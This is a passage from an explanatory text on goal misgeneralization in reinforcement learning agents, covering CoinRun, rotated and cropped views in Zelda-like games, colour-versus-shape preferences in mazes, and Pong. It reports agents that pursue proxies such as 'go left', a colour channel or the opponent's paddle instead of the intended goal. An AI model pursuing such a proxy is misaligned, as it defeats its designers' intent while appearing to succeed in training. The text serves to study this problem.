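The smallest weights that satisfy this are w₀ = n/(n + 1) and wᵢ = 1/(n + 1). In a new level the decoration is new too and has no weight, so the agent's action falls short by 1/(n + 1). The shortfall is half after one training level, 9% after ten and 0.5% after 200. If the decorative signal is *a* times as strong as the shared one, w₀ becomes n/(n + *a*²). This is a simple example of the effect of availability: with a decoration three times as strong, the agent needs nine times as many levels to reach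 the same shortfall.

Now suppose all levels use the same decorative input. The weights then have to meet only one condition, w₀ + w₁ = 1, and if the signals are equally strong, the smallest weights that meet it are one half each. They are still one half after a million levels. If that input goes blank in a new setting, the agent's action is half of what it should be.

Song and colleagues tested a richer linear control task, with 100 shared inputs and 1,000 decorative ones. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. It shrank when they added more linear layers, even though these layers don't let a policy express anything new. In another test they showed image networks only the decoration, so the networks could only memorise. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and an even larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise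 2. Bigger networks may therefore memorise this kind of input less readily, and the number of levels an agent needs depends on its network.

### How many levels close the gap

In the original CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels and compared their success on those levels with their success on new ones. They repeated the experiment in RandomMazes, where the agent has a memory and sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents with the IMPALA network solved.

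| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved nearly all of them but failed in a third of new ones. This gap between training and new levels almost vanished with 16,000 training levels in CoinRun, but closing it in the mazes took about four times as many. An agent using NatureCNN solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000.

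Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to generalise in the 16 Procgen games. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as in older benchmarks built on Atari console games. The agents mastered the first several levels in most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

Researchers still often train agents on 200 levels, and there is still a gap between scores in training levels and new ones. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, score all 16 games on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. Their agents reached about 0.9 in the training levels but at most 0.674 in new ones. The best result came from changing the resolution of the observation. As the researchers raised it from 48 to 112 pixels a side, with the same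 field of view, the gap fell from about 0.3 to 0.23.

This gain came from giving the agent sharper images. It was largest in games with small or distant objects, presumably because the added detail made the useful features easier to extract. It also required a suitable network, in this case one that averages each visual feature over the whole picture. The standard IMPALA network peaked at 0.527 with 80 pixels and got worse at higher resolutions. CoinRun gained little, since the usual 64 pixels already show its obstacles clearly.

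Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that a generalisation gap also means little unless we know what random play would score. In new CoinRun levels, random play scored 3.28 out of 10, against 5.72 for agents after a short training run. In Heist, the game behind the keys-and-chests experiment, agents trained on 200 levels scored 2.88 in new levels, while random play scored 3.15. Longer training raised the agents' score in the training levels to 6.94 but did not improve their score in new ones.

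### What more levels leave in place

Training on thousands of generated levels breaks the link between how a level looks and how to solve it. The Sonic timer would stop being a useful cue, because the right move at a given reading would change from level to level. But more levels can't break a link that the generator builds into all of them, such as the coin's position at the right-hand end. The agent that ran past the coin had trained on about six times as many levels as it took to nearly close the gap between training and test scores. Ordinary test levels keep the coin in the same place, so comparing those scores couldn't have revealed the problem.

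Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, had already warned that agents can overfit "on a higher level", to the generator. They first trained an agent on a single human-designed level of a simple *Zelda* game, where it had to fetch a key and leave through a door. It scored 6.97 out of 8 in that level but 0.28 in generated levels of medium difficulty, slightly below random play. Agents trained on generated levels did far better in new levels from the same generator, scoring 4.51 out of 6.87 at the hardest setting. But the same agents averaged between 0.88 and 3.74 in the five human-designed levels, where the maximum was 8 or 10.

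The contrast was starker in *Frogs*, where the player crosses roads and rivers. An agent trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five human-designed ones. One of those five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four resemble some generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the agent failed.

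This was probably a capability failure, because the goal is at the top of the screen in both kinds of level. The agent always moved towards the goal, but since the goal was always at the top, we can't tell whether the agent had learned to seek it or simply to go up. Testing the agent with the goal somewhere else would distinguish the two. Agents don't always overfit to a level generator. In *Solarfox*, a game about collecting gems, agents trained on generated levels also played the human-designed ones well.

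Later work has used far more levels. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents on physics puzzles in more than a million simulations at once, nearly all of them different, for up to a trillion steps. Performance kept improving, whereas earlier set-ups had stalled within ten billion steps. But the test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the scores can't show whether the agents rely on something that all the puzzles share.

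Using more generators is a better way to break such regularities. In *RLVE* (2025), language models trained on a larger collection of problem generators did better on 50 kinds of problem they hadn't trained on. A single generator could supply unlimited problems, but volume alone wasn't enough. The generators in a varied collection can still share a regularity if their designers all made the same choice without noticing.

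### Hiding a cue or randomising it

A designer who has identified a shared cue can hide or randomise it. In the linear example, hiding the shared decoration leaves the agent only the intended input, so w₀ has to be 1. Randomising the decoration gives it values unrelated to x. Any weight on it then causes errors, and with enough examples training pushes that weight towards zero.

An agent trained with a cue hidden doesn't learn to ignore it, so the designer may have to keep it hidden after training as well. Randomising the cue teaches the agent to ignore it while it is visible, but makes the task harder to learn.

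In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) replaced the black pixels in 16 Atari games, most of which have black backgrounds, with videos of driving cars. The videos came from the same pool of 840 in training and testing and had nothing to do with the right action. Agents lost little performance in some games and failed completely in others. The videos generally hurt performance more than random static did. Since the videos were no more useful in training than in testing, the drop reflects the difficulty of finding the relevant objects rather than reliance on a false cue.

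The same researchers put videos behind simulated walking and swimming robots, and performance hardly changed. They then replaced the entire image with random noise, and two of the training algorithms still learned equally good policies. The robots had been repeating a pattern of movement without using the camera. The researchers recommend the noise test for finding such agents.

Hiding parts of the observation can also slow learning. In 12 Atari games, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masked features that an earlier, stronger agent may have relied on spuriously. A standard agent then scored almost nothing in its first million steps, and its learning usually sped up only after three million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) proposes a less selective mask, which uses an object detector to remove everything except moving objects. This would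 remove the clouds in Sonic, but the designer has to rely on the detector to keep whatever the task requires.

Researchers can also combine the two methods without knowing the cue. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues covered several rectangles of each image with random colours, varying their size and position, so that the agent couldn't depend on any one patch. With 500 training levels, this improved success in new levels.

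Randomising the image does not remove a correlation that comes from where the level generator places objects. Procgen already varies CoinRun's textures from level to level, but the agent still ran past the coin.

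## Cropped and rotated views: an agent that learned to go left

A designer can change how the agent sees each level without changing the level generator. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tried this in simple arcade games seen from above. They suspected that agents struggle to learn general policies from a fixed camera that shows the whole level. The network has to track its own character, a small blob of pixels, before it can work out where anything else is relative to it. Agents in the first-person shooter *Doom* didn't seem to have this trouble. Ye and colleagues therefore redrew the picture around the character and compared agents trained on the same levels with and without the changes.

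### Moving, turning and cutting the picture

Translation shifts the picture so that the character is always at the centre, and black pixels fill the space beyond the edge of the level. A door three cells to the right of the character then appears at the same spot in the image wherever the character stands.

Rotation turns the picture so that the character always faces up, which also changes what the actions mean. If the character faces right in the game, the picture makes a quarter turn to bring right to the top, and an agent that chooses "up" moves the character right. The software has to turn each action back before passing it to the game. With the directions numbered clockwise (up 0, right 1, down 2, left 3), a character with heading h whose agent chooses action a moves in direction

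d = (a + h) mod 4

With the ordinary view, an agent can go left by choosing action 3 every time. With the rotated view, going left from heading h takes action a = (3 − h) mod 4, so an agent that can't tell its heading can't follow the rule. Ye and colleagues also started the character in a random direction, so that a memorised opening sequence would lead somewhere different each time. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could move right with the same action in every frame.

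Cropping shows only the cells near the character, a five-by-five patch in the paper's illustration. It is the only one of these changes that discards part of the picture. Because the patch moves with the character, cropping includes translation, so the changes combine to give six possible views.

### Every key on the left

Simple Zelda is a stripped-down version of the key-and-door game that Justesen and colleagues used. The character starts in the middle of a room without walls or enemies and has to fetch a key and reach a door. The key and door were always to the character's left in training and always to its right in the test. Each set had 1,190 levels, covering every possible placement on that side, so more training levels of the same kind could not have helped.

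Ye and colleagues trained three agents with each view and ran each agent 20 times on every level. The table shows the average percentage of test levels the agents won, including levels in three other games.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox | Boulderdash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| Translated | 3.8 | 1.0 | 86.1 | 0.2 |
| Cropped and translated | 14.9 | 5.2 | 90.7 | 0.8 |
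| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Translated and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| All three | 62.9 | 22.0 | 86.4 | 1.0 |

In Simple Zelda, agents won about 100% of the training levels whichever view they had. With the unmodified view, they won none of the test levels, although the key and the door were on the screen the whole time. Translating or cropping the view helped only a little. This is what one would expect if the agent had learned to go left, because with either change, repeating a single action still moves the character left.

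Rotation made the large difference. Rotation alone scored higher than all three changes together, but that gap is probably noise, since the rotation-only results varied by about ten points between agents. The drop to 49.0% when translation was added to rotation looks less likely to be noise, and Ye and colleagues don't explain it.

Rotation also changed what the agents saw in training. A key to the left of the character in the room appears on the left of the picture if the character faces up, on the right if it faces down, and above or below the character if it faces left or right. With random starting directions, the agents practised on keys in every part of the picture, even though every key was on the left of the room. Ye and colleagues describe this data augmentation, or added variety in the training images, as a side effect of their method. Part of the gain may therefore come from more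 varied training and part from hiding the compass direction, and the experiment can't separate the two.

It is also hard to say whether "go left" was a goal. The room has no obstacles, so walking left is little evidence that the agent kept any skill. The CoinRun agent is a clearer case of goal misgeneralization because it dodged enemies on its way past the coin.

### How the character's drawing revealed its heading

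The figures for rotation come from a corrected version of the experiment. In preliminary runs, agents won almost no test levels. Ye and colleagues examined records of the agents' movements and found that the agents just went left. Agents with the cropped, translated and rotated view also did this, although that view should have given them no way to tell which direction was left.

Ye and colleagues traced the problem to the few pixels that make up the character. They concluded that the agent inferred its true heading from how the character looked after rotation. This would happen if the game draws the character in the same orientation whichever way it faces, because rotating the view would then rotate the character by an angle that depends on the heading. An agent that reads h from the drawing needs to learn only four responses to go left every time.

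Replacing the drawing with a plain coloured square, which looks the same after any quarter turn, improved test performance in every experiment. Replacing all the other objects with squares as well did not improve it further.

A designer could easily miss this leak, because the cropped and rotated view appears to hide compass direction. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had a separating test and checked how the agents failed it. As with the *Sonic* scoreboard, the agent relied on a detail that a human player would hardly notice.

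The drawing was also a highly available cue, because in the centred view it was always in the same place, whereas the key could be anywhere. Cropping may even have made the leak more useful. When the key was outside the patch, the agent couldn't see where to go, and the best way to look for it in training was to go left. An agent that could read its heading would then have had good reason to use it.

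The square probably didn't remove every difference between left and right. After rotation, a test level with the key to the right of a character facing up gives the same picture as a training level with the key to the left of a character facing down. Training covered every placement on the left, so every test level has a training level that should look the same. If these pairs matched exactly, agents would win as often in the test as in training. They won at most 70.5% of the time in the test, so some difference must have remained in the input or in the game itself.

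### Zelda, Solarfox and Boulderdash

In the other three games, the agents trained on only five human-designed levels each. The tests measured how well they performed on new levels but didn't separate any particular proxy from the goal, so these results provide less evidence of what the agents were pursuing.

In Zelda, which adds walls and moving enemies, agents with all three changes won 22.0% of 45 new levels, while agents with any other view won at most 5.2%. Rotation barely helped agents that saw the whole level but quadrupled the success rate of agents with a cropped view. Ye and colleagues suggest that small patches from different levels look more alike than whole levels do. On the training levels, agents with all three changes won 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for agents with the unmodified view.

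The pattern was different in Solarfox, where a spaceship that never stops moving has to collect gems without hitting the edges of the map or enemy bullets. Translation alone raised the win rate on new levels from 49.0% to 86.1%, while rotation alone cut it to 1.5%. Rotation also reduced the training win rate from 87.7% to 29.5%, so these agents had trouble learning even the training levels. Ye and colleagues think success depends on the ship's distance from gems, bullets and edges, which may be harder to extract when the whole picture rotates and the ship isn't at its centre.

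No view worked in Boulderdash. The character has to collect ten diamonds before it leaves, and the picture doesn't show how many it has. Agents had no memory beyond the last four frames, so no change of viewpoint could give them the count. They won at most 30% of the training levels and 1% of new ones. Agents with a cropped view did worst in training, at 8.3% and 10.7%.

### A centred view of the whole room

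Cropping shows the agent less of the level and puts everything it sees in coordinates centred on itself. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) had already reported an experiment that separates these two changes.

Their agent followed written instructions in a nine-by-nine-cell room. It learned to pick up ten objects but practised placing only three of them on a bed. In the test, it had to put the other seven on the bed. Agents with a fixed view of the whole room succeeded in 99% of training trials and 40% of test trials. When agents saw only a five-by-five-cell window centred on themselves, they learned more slowly and reached 93% in training, but test success rose to 60%.

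Centring the view accounted for the entire gain, and restricting it added nothing measurable. Hill and colleagues tested whether the smaller view had made the agent more robust by forcing it to remember what it had seen. They trained agents with a centred window so large that the whole room was always in view. These agents succeeded in 64% of test trials, which is not significantly different from the 60% achieved with the smaller view.

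In the fixed view, an object that the agent carried covered the agent's square, so the agent had to remember which object it was under. Hill and colleagues also ruled this out as the explanation by making the agent visible behind the object, which didn't help (38%, against 42% when the object hid it). They attribute the benefit to the agent always being in the same place in the image.

The conclusion that partial observability alone doesn't produce the gain goes slightly beyond what the reported control supports. The control, a centred view of the whole room, shows that the gain doesn't require a restricted view. Testing whether restriction could help by itself would also require a view that hides part of the room but keeps its fixed coordinates. Each condition had only five agents. The task also tested whether a skill carried over to new objects, so even a clear result about coordinates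 wouldn't show which goal an agent would learn.

### Learning from demonstrations in a single layout

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer et al., 2020) compared the two kinds of view in imitation learning, where the agent copies demonstrations instead of learning from a reward. A simulated robot with a gripper had to complete tasks such as pushing a block into a corner or driving into a coloured region. For each task it had ten human demonstrations, all from the same starting layout, so they were consistent with both the intended goal and a fixed series of movements.

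The standard view kept the robot in the same position and orientation in the image, and the alternative was a fixed view of the workspace. Toyer and colleagues trained agents by behavioural cloning and by GAIL. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. GAIL rewards an agent for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. Scores run from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstration.

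| Method and view | Original layout | Random layout | New block colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, agent-centred | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Behavioural cloning, fixed | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GAIL, agent-centred | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| GAIL, fixed | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The agent-centred view helped most when the layout changed. It didn't help when only the colours changed, which suggests that it made agents less sensitive to position without making them more robust in general. The results are averages over tasks of very different difficulty, so the small differences mean little.

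The robots' movements are more informative. When the task was to drive into a region, robots with the agent-centred view tended to turn until they faced the region and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. Robots with the fixed view often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner once the region had moved.

Even so, a score of 0.22 is poor. Almost all the success in new layouts came from the two simplest tasks, and scores on the others were near zero. An agent-centred view can't prevent the robot from memorising movements. In a task where it had to push out the one block that didn't match its surroundings, the robot drove in a similar forward arc wherever it started.

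### When a smaller window does help

In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) varied the size of level-building agents' observation windows while always keeping them centred. They trained the agents to edit a map tile by tile and rewarded them for creating a long path from a player to a door. The training maps were 16 by 16 tiles. Some agents saw an 8-by-8 window and others a 31-by-31 window, which is just large enough to include the whole map from any position.

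On maps of the training size, agents with the large window averaged a reward of 51, against 22 for agents with the small window. On maps of 32 by 32 tiles the order reversed, with averages of −15 for the large window and 59 for the small one. Both views were centred on the agent, so coordinates can't explain the difference.

Earle and colleagues suspect that the large window leaked the agent's absolute position. To fill the window near the edge of a map, the software added special border tiles, which an agent could probably use to work out where it was and build the same memorised maze every time. On a larger map, the border was in the wrong place or out of sight. The small window often contained no border, so the agent had to rely on local patterns. When the training maps varied in shape, the large window lost its advantage even on maps like those in training (19 against 20), presumably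 because no single memorised maze fitted them all.

The walls in Hill's centred view of the whole room must have given a similar clue to absolute position, yet it did no harm, perhaps because the tests differed. Hill's agents met new combinations of objects and instructions, but the room stayed the same size. Knowing their absolute position therefore could not mislead them as it could the level builders, which were tested on a new map size.

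The smallest window isn't always best, however. In a follow-up, *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Earle, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three agents edited the same map. On 32-by-32 maps, the reward was 375 with a 3-by-3 window, 290 with a 16-by-16 window and 260 with the full view. But when a single agent had just enough steps to cover the map once, the 16-by-16 window did best, with a reward of 125, compared with 102 for the 3-by-3 window. The full view again did worst, at 80.

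### Changing the coordinates and hiding nothing

The most direct recent test of coordinates doesn't use images. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a list of the objects in a game with their positions and velocities. One version measured positions from a fixed corner of the screen. The other measured them from an anchor, usually the player's character. For an object at position p and an anchor at position q with heading φ, the agent received

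Δp = R(−φ)(p − q)

The subtraction translates the coordinates, and the matrix R(−φ) rotates them. Both versions list every object, so the agent sees the same amount of the scene in each.

In 13 Atari games, the researchers used only the subtraction. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the relative coordinates raised the score of a transformer, a network that can compare the objects with one another, from 0.54 to 1.10, and the score of a simpler network from 0.62 to 0.77. In modified versions of the games that the agents had never seen, the transformer lost 30% of its performance with fixed coordinates and 4% with relative ones.

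Derstroff and colleagues also used rotation in a game of tag, where the agent has to catch a moving target among distractors. The agent made 22.4 catches per episode with coordinates relative to the player and 1.8 with fixed coordinates. It made 20.7 catches when coordinates were relative to the target, but only 1.4 when they were relative to a stationary landmark.

Coordinates measured from a landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so the landmark result shows that this property can't account for the 22.4 catches. The agent seems to benefit from the change of coordinates because it receives the direction and distance to the target without having to calculate them. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the change makes the useful cue more available without altering its predictivity. It also hides very little information, since the agent can still work out the distance between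 any two objects, and stationary objects can reveal its own position in the scene.

Removing absolute coordinates from the input may work better than keeping them and adding relative ones. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) tested a similar choice with world models, networks that predict what an agent will observe after each action. Each model was trained in one room of a four-room grid and tested in the others. Models that received the agent's global position and direction made larger errors in the new rooms, while those that received only the distances to nearby obstacles remained much more stable. Models that received both fell in between, so adding the distances didn't stop them from relying on global position and direction. Mesbah and Wu caution that they designed the distance features to be insensitive to a change of room, and prediction errors are only indirect evidence about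 what an agent would pursue.

These later experiments all measure skill or prediction in new settings, and none repeats the left-right test with a known proxy. The mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese would be a natural candidate for such a test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their mouse a fixed view of the full 15-by-15 grid. Rotating the view would make it harder for the mouse to go up and left by habit, but it could still head for the corner, which would remain visible as a place where two walls meet. Cropping the view would hide the corner until the mouse came close, along with any cheese outside the window.

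## Maze: an agent that follows a colour channel

The mouse that ran to the corner could rely on position because its cheese never moved in training. In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues removed that option by placing the goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random. After training, they made the agent choose between a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a red line, which had the right shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

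The natural interpretation is that the agent had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines, and Langosco and colleagues describe the result as generalising by colour. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) had already reported a similar preference in a simulated agent that learned equal numbers of shape and colour words and came to favour colour when the two conflicted.

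Whether the choice counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Each training maze held only one object, so the reward did not determine whether the agent should go to a red line or a yellow gem. Even a policy of going to whatever isn't part of the maze would have earned full reward.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents, tested them in more than 10 million episodes, and traced much of the apparent preference for colour to how the image stores colours.

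### Objects that vanish at 64 pixels

A person watching the game sees an image 512 pixels wide, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64. The largest mazes are 25 cells wide, so each cell is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image erased the line completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. The objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels, hardly enough to show a shape. The gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

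These figures suggest how much of the 89% visibility alone could produce. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and reaches either one equally often when it can see both or neither. Its chance of taking the gem is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

An agent with no preference would take the gem in 65% of levels, so the baseline for the observed 89% is 65% rather than 50%. The observed rate is still well above that, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak because of the higher baseline. They also suspect that agents learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, for levels where the goal was invisible.

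The 64-pixel image is a convention from early benchmarks. When Trumpp and colleagues raised the resolution, scores improved in some games, including Maze. At 112 pixels, a cell in the largest maze is about four and a half pixels wide. They measured reward but didn't test whether a sharper image makes agents rely more on shape.

### A smaller maze and a measure of preference

To remove the visibility problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the maze at five by five cells and redrew the objects in pure colours. They also removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train hundreds. The first agent they trained reproduced the original result.

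An agent's preference for an object was measured as the share of 1,000 new levels in which it reached that object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. In a test with a yellow line and an invisible object, the agent hit the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time. A score of 80% therefore counts as a full preference, and 50% as none.

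The researchers measured competence by average episode length. Trained agents needed about four steps to reach a goal, while an agent moving at random needed 96. Together, the two measures distinguish an agent that capably pursues the gem from one that reaches it by chance. The average can mislead if an agent solves most levels quickly but gets stuck in the rest, though the researchers rarely saw this.

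They then trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference but remained competent. Many of the same agents preferred the line to the gem when the line was green instead of red. If these agents simply valued colour over shape, a green line should have been no more attractive than a red one.

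### What yellow looks like to the agent

The agent's image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue, with values from 0 to 255. A pure yellow pixel has the values (255, 255, 0), so a yellow line on a black background appears as an identical bright line in the red and green channels and is invisible in the blue channel. An agent can find the line using red, green or both, and the training reward is the same in each case.

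The table shows which objects appear in the red and green channels when the background is black.

| Choice offered | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line or green line | Red line only | Green line only |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Gem only | Gem only |

An agent that learned to find the goal through the green channel chooses a yellow gem over a red line because the line is missing from that channel. It therefore appears to prefer colour to shape. If the line is green instead, the green channel contains exactly the pattern that led to reward in training, along with a gem of the same brightness. The same agent then goes to the line and appears to prefer shape to colour. An agent that uses the red channel does the reverse.

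Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour. But brightness in the green channel alone doesn't explain why some agents clearly preferred the green line to a gem that was just as bright in that channel. An agent that sought any bright patch would choose each object about equally often, so these agents must also have used something about the line's form, even if only the number of bright pixels.

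### How the background favours a channel

The channel account predicts that red and green are interchangeable, but in the first tests far more agents preferred the line to the gem when the line was green than when it was red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to the maze's background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels.

As a made-up example, suppose a sandy background has a red value of 200 and a green value of 120. A yellow line exceeds the background by 55 in the red channel and by 135 in the green. Both channels mark the goal equally reliably, but the larger difference makes the green signal more available. More agents would then learn to use green, and more would later ignore a red line.

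The researchers tested this by training 100 new agents with plain black in place of the textures. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. The asymmetry also disappeared with a grey background, although more agents lost competence in that setting. So a designer who chose the textures as decoration would have influenced which objects the agent later pursued.

### Same training, different preferences

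With black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. All the agents had gone through the same training procedure with different seeds.

If the choice of channel explains the original result, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this with an R² of 0.56, meaning that one preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. Sampling error can't explain much of the rest, because with 1,000 levels per test, each agent's score has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently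 learned something about both colour and shape.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the channel account. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization, because the goal appeared only in the red channel and the agents had no other channel to follow. But when the agents could choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. The yellow line is identical to the training goal in the red channel, so an agent using only that channel should have favoured it.

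Ramanauskas and Şimşek leave this unexplained. One possibility is that the agents still received the green channel, but no goal had appeared in it during training, so their response to a bright green signal depended on their random starting weights. Some agents would then approach the yellow line and others would avoid it. This might also explain why one agent trained on the red line later capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was green.

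### Outliers among 512 agents

The researchers next trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, so the agents had more ways to learn the task. Each agent then faced 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two others didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were single-channel colours, which is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly competent in every test.

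A search through so many agents and tests will turn up some oddities by chance. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its scores were so close to 50% that the researchers dismissed the cycle as a statistical artefact. Agent-439's preference is too strong to dismiss in the same way, but how common such agents are remains uncertain. Finding one in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

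Small experiments would usually miss such an agent. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of getting one, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Comparing one agent trained with a mask to one trained without it is weak evidence of the mask's effect, because the seed alone could explain the difference.

The maze experiment can't separate the effects of the starting weights and the training levels, because each seed changed both. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately, in a different task. Neither affected accuracy on familiar data, but both affected behaviour on unfamiliar data to a similar extent, by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

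Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether similar outliers exist among large AI models, where training hundreds of copies is infeasible. The closest evidence is from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten seeds at each of five language model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about halfway between chance and perfect. *PolyPythias* found two outliers, both with visible spikes in their training loss. Agent-439's training scores probably did not set it apart, which would make it harder to catch. Ten seeds per size are also too few to reveal a one-in-500 outlier.

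### What the designer can settle

Resolution and colour coding determine which descriptions of the goal an agent can learn. At 64 pixels, shapes in a large maze are barely visible, and a yellow line on a black background does not appear in the blue channel. Several descriptions remain possible, and the random seed helps determine which one the agent learns.

Removing the green channel from the input, both during and after training, would make pure yellow and pure red identical, so the agent could no longer use colour to choose the yellow gem over the red line. Converting the image to greyscale would be less effective, because the usual formula makes yellow about three times as bright as red. Even with a single channel, an agent that goes to any bright object would earn full reward. To teach the agent to seek lines, the designer would also have to put gems in the training mazes and give no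 reward for them.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalisations, and that real images rarely contain pure colours. They expect more complex visual agents to show a real preference between colour and shape. They also note that an explanation of one trained agent may not apply to an agent retrained with another seed.

### A later maze where shape counts for more

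Brown and Young used a different image network and slightly more detailed mazes, and found that shape usually outweighed colour. Each cell was 16 pixels wide, compared with about 13 in the simplified maze, so resolution alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Their goals were black, red or blue. Red and blue each use a single channel, so agents could not choose between channels as they can with yellow.

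The order also depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects of other shapes, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the strength of a feature's effect on generalisation was 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black.

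Black was also the colour of the maze walls, so it did little to distinguish a goal from its surroundings. Agents trained on black goals generalised by shape rather than by colour. This suggests that a designer can steer an agent away from colour by making colour uninformative while leaving the shape visible. However, Brown and Young used only one seed per training sequence, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies.

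Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent's preference for the shared colour grew stronger and it learned only a weak preference for the new shape. If a designer hides or recolours a cue only late in training, the agent may therefore keep the preference it has learned.

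## Pong: an agent that watches the opponent instead of the ball

In the maze, a designer couldn't hide the goal's yellow color without changing how the goal looked. In the video game *Pong*, agents came to rely on the opponent's paddle, a separate object that a designer can hide without changing anything else.

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. Under the usual scoring, described in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), an agent gets +1 when the opponent misses and −1 when it misses, and the first side to win 21 points wins the match. Agents trained on the Atari version often reach the maximum score of 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered that agents can play this well while largely ignoring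 the ball, using the position of the opponent's paddle to place their own.

### An opponent that tracks the ball

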